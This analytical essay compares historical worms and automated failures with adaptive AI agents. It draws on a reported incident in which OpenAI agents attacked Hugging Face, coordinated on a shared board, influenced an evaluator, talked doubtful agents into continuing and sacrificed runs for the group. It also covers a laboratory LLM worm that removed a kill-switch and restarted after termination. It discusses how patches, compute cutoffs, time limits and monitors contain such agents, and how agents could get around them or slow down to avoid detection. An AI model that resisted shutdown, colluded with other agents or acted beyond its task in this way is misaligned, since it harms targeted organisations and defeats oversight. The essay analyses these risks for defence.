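Suppose, for illustration, that a fixed program has a p of 2% and a q of 90%, which makes H 0.2%. An agent that understands corrections might get out of control half as often, with a p of 1%. If it can also get around some defences, and q falls to 70%, H rises to 0.3%. The agent would then get out of control less often than the fixed program but be more dangerous overall. If q fell only to 85%, H would be 0.15%, and the agent would be safer than the fixed program. The old cases can't provide a value of p or q for AI agents.

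A catalogue of historical precedents for AI catastrophe, published in January 2026, avoids the gap between fixed and adaptive systems by relying heavily on people, who can adapt. Its examples include Cortés in Mexico, the Normans in England, the British East India Company and Bismarck, all of whom could replan and anticipate their opponents. But most of them also wanted power, so they are precedents for power-seeking agents, and we can learn little from them about reckless ones. The catalogue also includes few of the many would-be conquerors who failed.

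The same catalogue describes Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as code that models its environment and adapts to it. Stuxnet searched for particular industrial controllers, changed how they ran the centrifuges and showed the operators false readings. Its programmers had done the planning before they released it, so calling the worm adaptive credits it with abilities that were theirs.

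### Arguing by analogy

Some critics object to the method as a whole. In *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people often use analogies about AI as rhetoric, without explaining why AI should behave like the thing they compare it to. Writers can also choose whichever comparison suits their conclusion. A pessimist can compare AI to an invading species, while an optimist can compare it to a well-brought-up child. Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea, but wants arguments about risk to rest on evidence about AI itself.

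His criticism applies to the precedents here. Writers have used the Morris worm to support both alarm and reassurance, and in each case the conclusion depended on which features the writer selected. Direct evidence about AI agents has also become much easier to get. In 2014, when Bostrom wrote about the Flash Crash, there were no language-model agents to study. Writers can now test whether an agent will try another route when the first is blocked, and the results are better evidence about agents than the behavior of any worm.

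Matthijs Maas, who collected dozens of metaphors for AI in a 2023 review, is more concerned with their effect on policy. He argues that a comparison can shape what lawmakers see as the problem before anyone has checked whether the comparison fits. A lawmaker who has the Morris worm in mind may fund emergency response teams, while one who thinks of Three Mile Island may require a licence before anyone switches on an AI system. Maas asks people to choose and test their analogies more carefully rather than abandon them, which would hardly be possible with an unfamiliar technology.

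A defender of the precedents can reply that experiments also have gaps. No laboratory can safely reproduce an outbreak on the whole internet, and tests of AI agents provide little evidence of how a tired security team will behave on a weekend. Old incidents may be the best evidence on those questions. The defender still has to name the mechanism that the two cases share, so that others can check the claim. An example is "Slammer spread faster than people could respond, and so would any program that carries one finished attack." The claim that "AI is the next Slammer" is too vague to check and could mislead readers, since the worm built by Guan and colleagues took five days to capture half of a small network.

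## Whether the difference makes the precedents understate or overstate the risk

An agent can adapt, which weakens some of the measures that stopped the old programs. But it can also understand a reason to stop, and it needs far more computing power than a worm does. The precedents may therefore understate or overstate the danger, depending on which measure defenders rely on and how long a reckless agent has a reason to keep going.

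### One patch among several flaws

Guan and colleagues argue that patching stopped earlier worms because each carried a finite set of attacks. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when that set is larger or has no fixed limit.

Suppose one worm exploits a single flaw, which is present on 67% of the machines in a network. Once every owner has installed the patch, the worm can't reach any of them. A second worm can use any of five flaws. Each is present on 20% of machines, and a machine with one flaw is no more likely than any other to have a second. A machine is safe only if it has none of the five, so the share that the worm can reach is

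1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

After every owner has patched one of the flaws, the share is still

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

The two worms are equally dangerous until somebody releases a patch. The table continues the example and adds an agent that finds another equally common flaw whenever defenders fix one.

| Flaws patched | Worm with one flaw | Worm with five flaws | Agent that replaces each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
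| 1 | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 49% | 67% |
| 3 | 0% | 36% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The worm with five flaws still has a fixed set of attacks, and patching the fifth flaw ends its outbreak. Only the agent in the last column has to replan, and the example assumes favorable conditions for it. Common flaws run out, so each new one will probably be on fewer machines than the last. Attacks also fail, and the success rate in the experiment by Guan and colleagues was only 44%. At that rate, one attempt at each of the five flaws would capture about 37% of machines instead of 67%, though repeated attempts would bring the figure back up.

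The example also assumes that flaws are spread independently, but a badly maintained machine tends to have several. If all five flaws were on the same 20% of machines, the worm could infect only those machines, but patching one flaw wouldn't protect any of them. Defenders would do better to find those machines and repair or disconnect them.

### Varied systems and lucky stops

The Morris worm of 1988 ran on only two types of computer, so it couldn't infect most machines on the network. Guan and colleagues built a test network with five families of Linux and versions of Windows Server from 2008 to 2022. Their worm did best at turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's on Linux and similar systems, where it succeeded 72% of the time. Against websites, Windows permissions and passwords, it succeeded 34% to 49% of the time. The variety of systems slowed the worm, but it still succeeded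 against some targets of each kind.

Averaged across machines, the worm also succeeded about as often against common mistakes (55%) as against published software flaws (52%). A fixed worm has particular trouble with such mistakes because they differ from machine to machine.

This is good evidence that variety alone won't stop an adaptive worm, but it doesn't show how many real machines would resist one, because the researchers had planted a weakness in every target. The results also suggest that some systems are safer because the model was not as well trained on them. Guan and colleagues think the worm did poorly against Windows partly because most of the model's training material on administering Windows was written for people clicking through menus. A network of only Windows servers might have resisted this worm better than the mixed one did, although newer models may be better trained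 on Windows.

Luck may also stop adaptive agents less often than fixed programs. WannaCry's web address worked as an off switch because every copy of the original version checked it. The laboratory worm, by contrast, sometimes found and removed the faulty safety check that was shutting down its new copies.

However, agents built on the same model can share mistakes, just as copies of a worm do. The July agents' mistake about OpenAI's grader prolonged the attack, but a different shared mistake might have ended it. Defenders were also lucky in July when many of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons unrelated to the attack. This could happen because the agents depended on one company's machines. Defenders may benefit less from program errors with agents than they did with worms, and more from where the program runs.

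### Agents that can understand a reason to stop

The most direct argument that the precedents overstate the risk is that an agent can foresee harm and decline to cause it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as finding out what it could do and being somewhat cautious. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part and that a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

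The agents could also follow limits they set for each other. Wijk and colleagues describe a team that had agreed only one member would write to a shared store. When an important file disappeared and that member didn't respond, another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. In a separate case, an agent tried to force its machine to restart and was never heard from again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment, whereas copies of the Morris worm had no way to warn each other.

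These limits protected the agents' own project, so they are weak evidence about whether agents will obey limits set by people. The same agents ignored the rules that came with their task. An agent that understands an order to stop can also understand an argument for continuing, and in July a message from another agent was sometimes enough to overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

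Carlsmith argues that penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He also expects more capable systems to show fewer warning signs, because they can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. Foresight makes an agent safer if it is trying to avoid harm, but it also helps an agent that is only trying to avoid detection.

Good judgement in most agents reduces the harm that a typical one does, but it doesn't make a large group safe. If 99 out of 100 agents would decline to attack a company, a group of 500 would still include about five that would attack. One agent's discovery was enough to start the main attack on Hugging Face.

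### Cutting off computing power

Unlike Slammer, which could run on any machine it infected, an AI agent needs a language model, and therefore a powerful processor or a connection to one. Carlsmith counts computing power among the resources that could limit an AI system seeking power, and notes that it may be widespread but also in high demand. An owner who pays for scarce processors has a reason to check what is using them.

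This argument is strong for most agents in use today. They run on machines that their developer or customer controls, and once that company cuts them off, their inventiveness no longer matters. After the July incident, OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model responsible, so nobody could casually start it again.

The argument is weaker against a worm that carries its own model. Guan and colleagues point out that the types of GPU they used have shipped in the millions, and that an attacker who steals computing power pays nothing for each new infection. They add that disabling only some of the captured machines would not stop the worm, because the surviving copies would carry on and could reinfect cleaned machines.

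That can't be true of every subset, because only five of the 33 machines in the paper's network represented computers with GPUs, and a copy on any of the other 28 would have to send its requests to a machine that had one. If defenders disconnected every GPU the worm could reach, the remaining copies couldn't plan anything. To eradicate Code Red, by contrast, owners had to clean every infected server. The paper suggests that a future worm could also use stolen access to commercial models. This would give it more computing power, but the companies that run those models could cut off that part of its supply.

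### Defenders with the same tools

Hugging Face used AI to detect the July attack and later to reconstruct it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the oddity that a Chinese open-weight model helped an American company deal with an out-of-control American model. Open-weight models put a worm like the laboratory one beyond any company's control, but they also gave Hugging Face an alternative when commercial models refused its requests, and nobody could withdraw it.

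Defenders may even have an advantage in one respect, because an attacker has to turn a weakness into a working attack, while a defender only has to fix it. The laboratory worm identified weaknesses in more machines than it managed to take over. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to search an organisation's own network and patch the weaknesses it finds.

They caution that finding weaknesses isn't enough, because defenders also have to check that each patch works and install it quickly. They say an AI-driven worm could start using a newly published flaw within hours. If an organisation takes weeks to approve patches, finding flaws faster will mainly lengthen its list of things to fix.

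Defenders also pay more for the tools than a thief does. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol in six days, though OpenAI gave them access for free. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they believe a competent person with enough time would have made fewer errors. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

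Defensive tools also have to be running when an attack starts. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer that blocks risky actions in its products, and when the company later ran it on records from the incident, it flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that people are addressing AI's problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought", and expects more such incidents. The July incident supports his complaint, but it also shows that better use of existing tools could have prevented much of the harm.

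### What recklessness changes

All of these arguments apply to power-seeking agents too. But a reckless agent aims only to finish its task, so it has no standing reason to keep running afterwards. A reader commenting on Cotra's post suggested that the July agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. If so, a safeguard was an obstacle to them only while the task lasted.

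A second toy example shows how much difference the end of a task can make. Suppose defenders need two days to prepare each fix, and each fix has a 0.25 chance of holding. If it doesn't hold, the agent gets round it and they start again. They need four fixes on average, so containment takes

2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 days

Now suppose the agent's run ends on day three. The harm can't last longer than that, even if no fix has held. A quarter of the time, the first fix holds after two days, and otherwise the run continues until the third, so the average is

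0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 days

A fixed program would run for two days if the first fix always stopped it. The ability to get around fixes therefore adds six days to an open-ended run, but only 18 hours to a run that ends on day three.

In three of these four cases, the harm stops because the run ends. Defenders who don't know this may credit their latest fix. A similar mistake could easily have happened in July, since most of the attacking agents had stopped running a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest.

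A time limit gives an agent less time to do harm, and may also stop it before it reaches its riskiest ideas. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort.

### When the end of a run doesn't end the harm

The cap on harm weakens quickly as runs get longer. If the run in the example could last ten days, the average would rise to about 6.1 days. With a limit of 30 days, it would be 7.9, barely better than having no limit.

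Some tasks have no natural end, such as keeping a company's website running. Shutting down an agent assigned such a task would interfere with the task, so even an agent with no interest in power might try to prevent the shutdown. The laboratory worm that arranged for a copy to restart after termination seems to have done so for a similar reason.

With many copies, the limit applies to each run, not to the whole episode. OpenAI launched more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the message board that earlier agents had started. If a company starts a new three-day run every morning, some agents will be running at all times until the company stops launching them.

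Agents can also pass their goals on. Suppose each three-day run hands its unfinished work to one successor with probability r, and defenders do nothing. The work then continues for an average of

3 ÷ (1 − r) days

This is six days if r is 0.5 and 30 days if r is 0.9. If each run hands its work to more than one successor on average, the number of agents can keep growing, much like the number of copies of a worm.

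The July agents did pass work on, most notably when one with a much larger budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the main message board. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments that led back to this new coordinator. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and copied a method its earlier users had invented for signing messages.

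The agents' lack of concern for their own survival helped the project continue. A shared project can outlast every agent working on it, even if individual agents have no reason to outlast their tasks. Some agents recruited others that had almost used up their budgets, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but the others persuaded it. Each sacrifice ended one run and was meant to give the remaining agents useful information.

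### What carries over either way

Automated systems can do a great deal before people react, and this lesson of the old cases holds whether or not the program can adapt. Hugging Face said the attack on it involved "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). At about 04:40 on Saturday 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. By 06:00 the number of agents taking part was climbing rapidly, and by noon hundreds had joined.

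OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In July this would probably have been fast enough, because the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. It would have been too slow for Slammer, which reached more than 90% of its targets in ten minutes. At Knight Capital, it would have allowed two-thirds of the disastrous trading. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which researchers recommended for fast worms after Slammer.

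Shared dependencies also increase the risk from both fixed programs and adaptive agents. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes relied on the same package service, so flaws in that service undid their isolation. The faulty security update of 2024 did worldwide damage through a shared dependency, although it made no decisions. OpenAI is now building controls that would limit both worms and agents by ensuring that the loss of one service can't by itself give access to the internet or to OpenAI's other networks.

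Late detection may matter more than either. OpenAI took eleven days to learn that its agents were back online and attacking other companies. In the toy example of two-day fixes, making every fix hold would shorten an open-ended episode by six days, while noticing the July agents at once would have saved eleven days. Knight Capital's staff also failed to act on early warnings.

An agent's ability to adapt could still make it harder to detect. The Morris worm and OpenAI's agents both drew attention by overloading the systems they used. The worm could not have slowed down to avoid notice, but an agent that expected staff to investigate a crash could send fewer messages.
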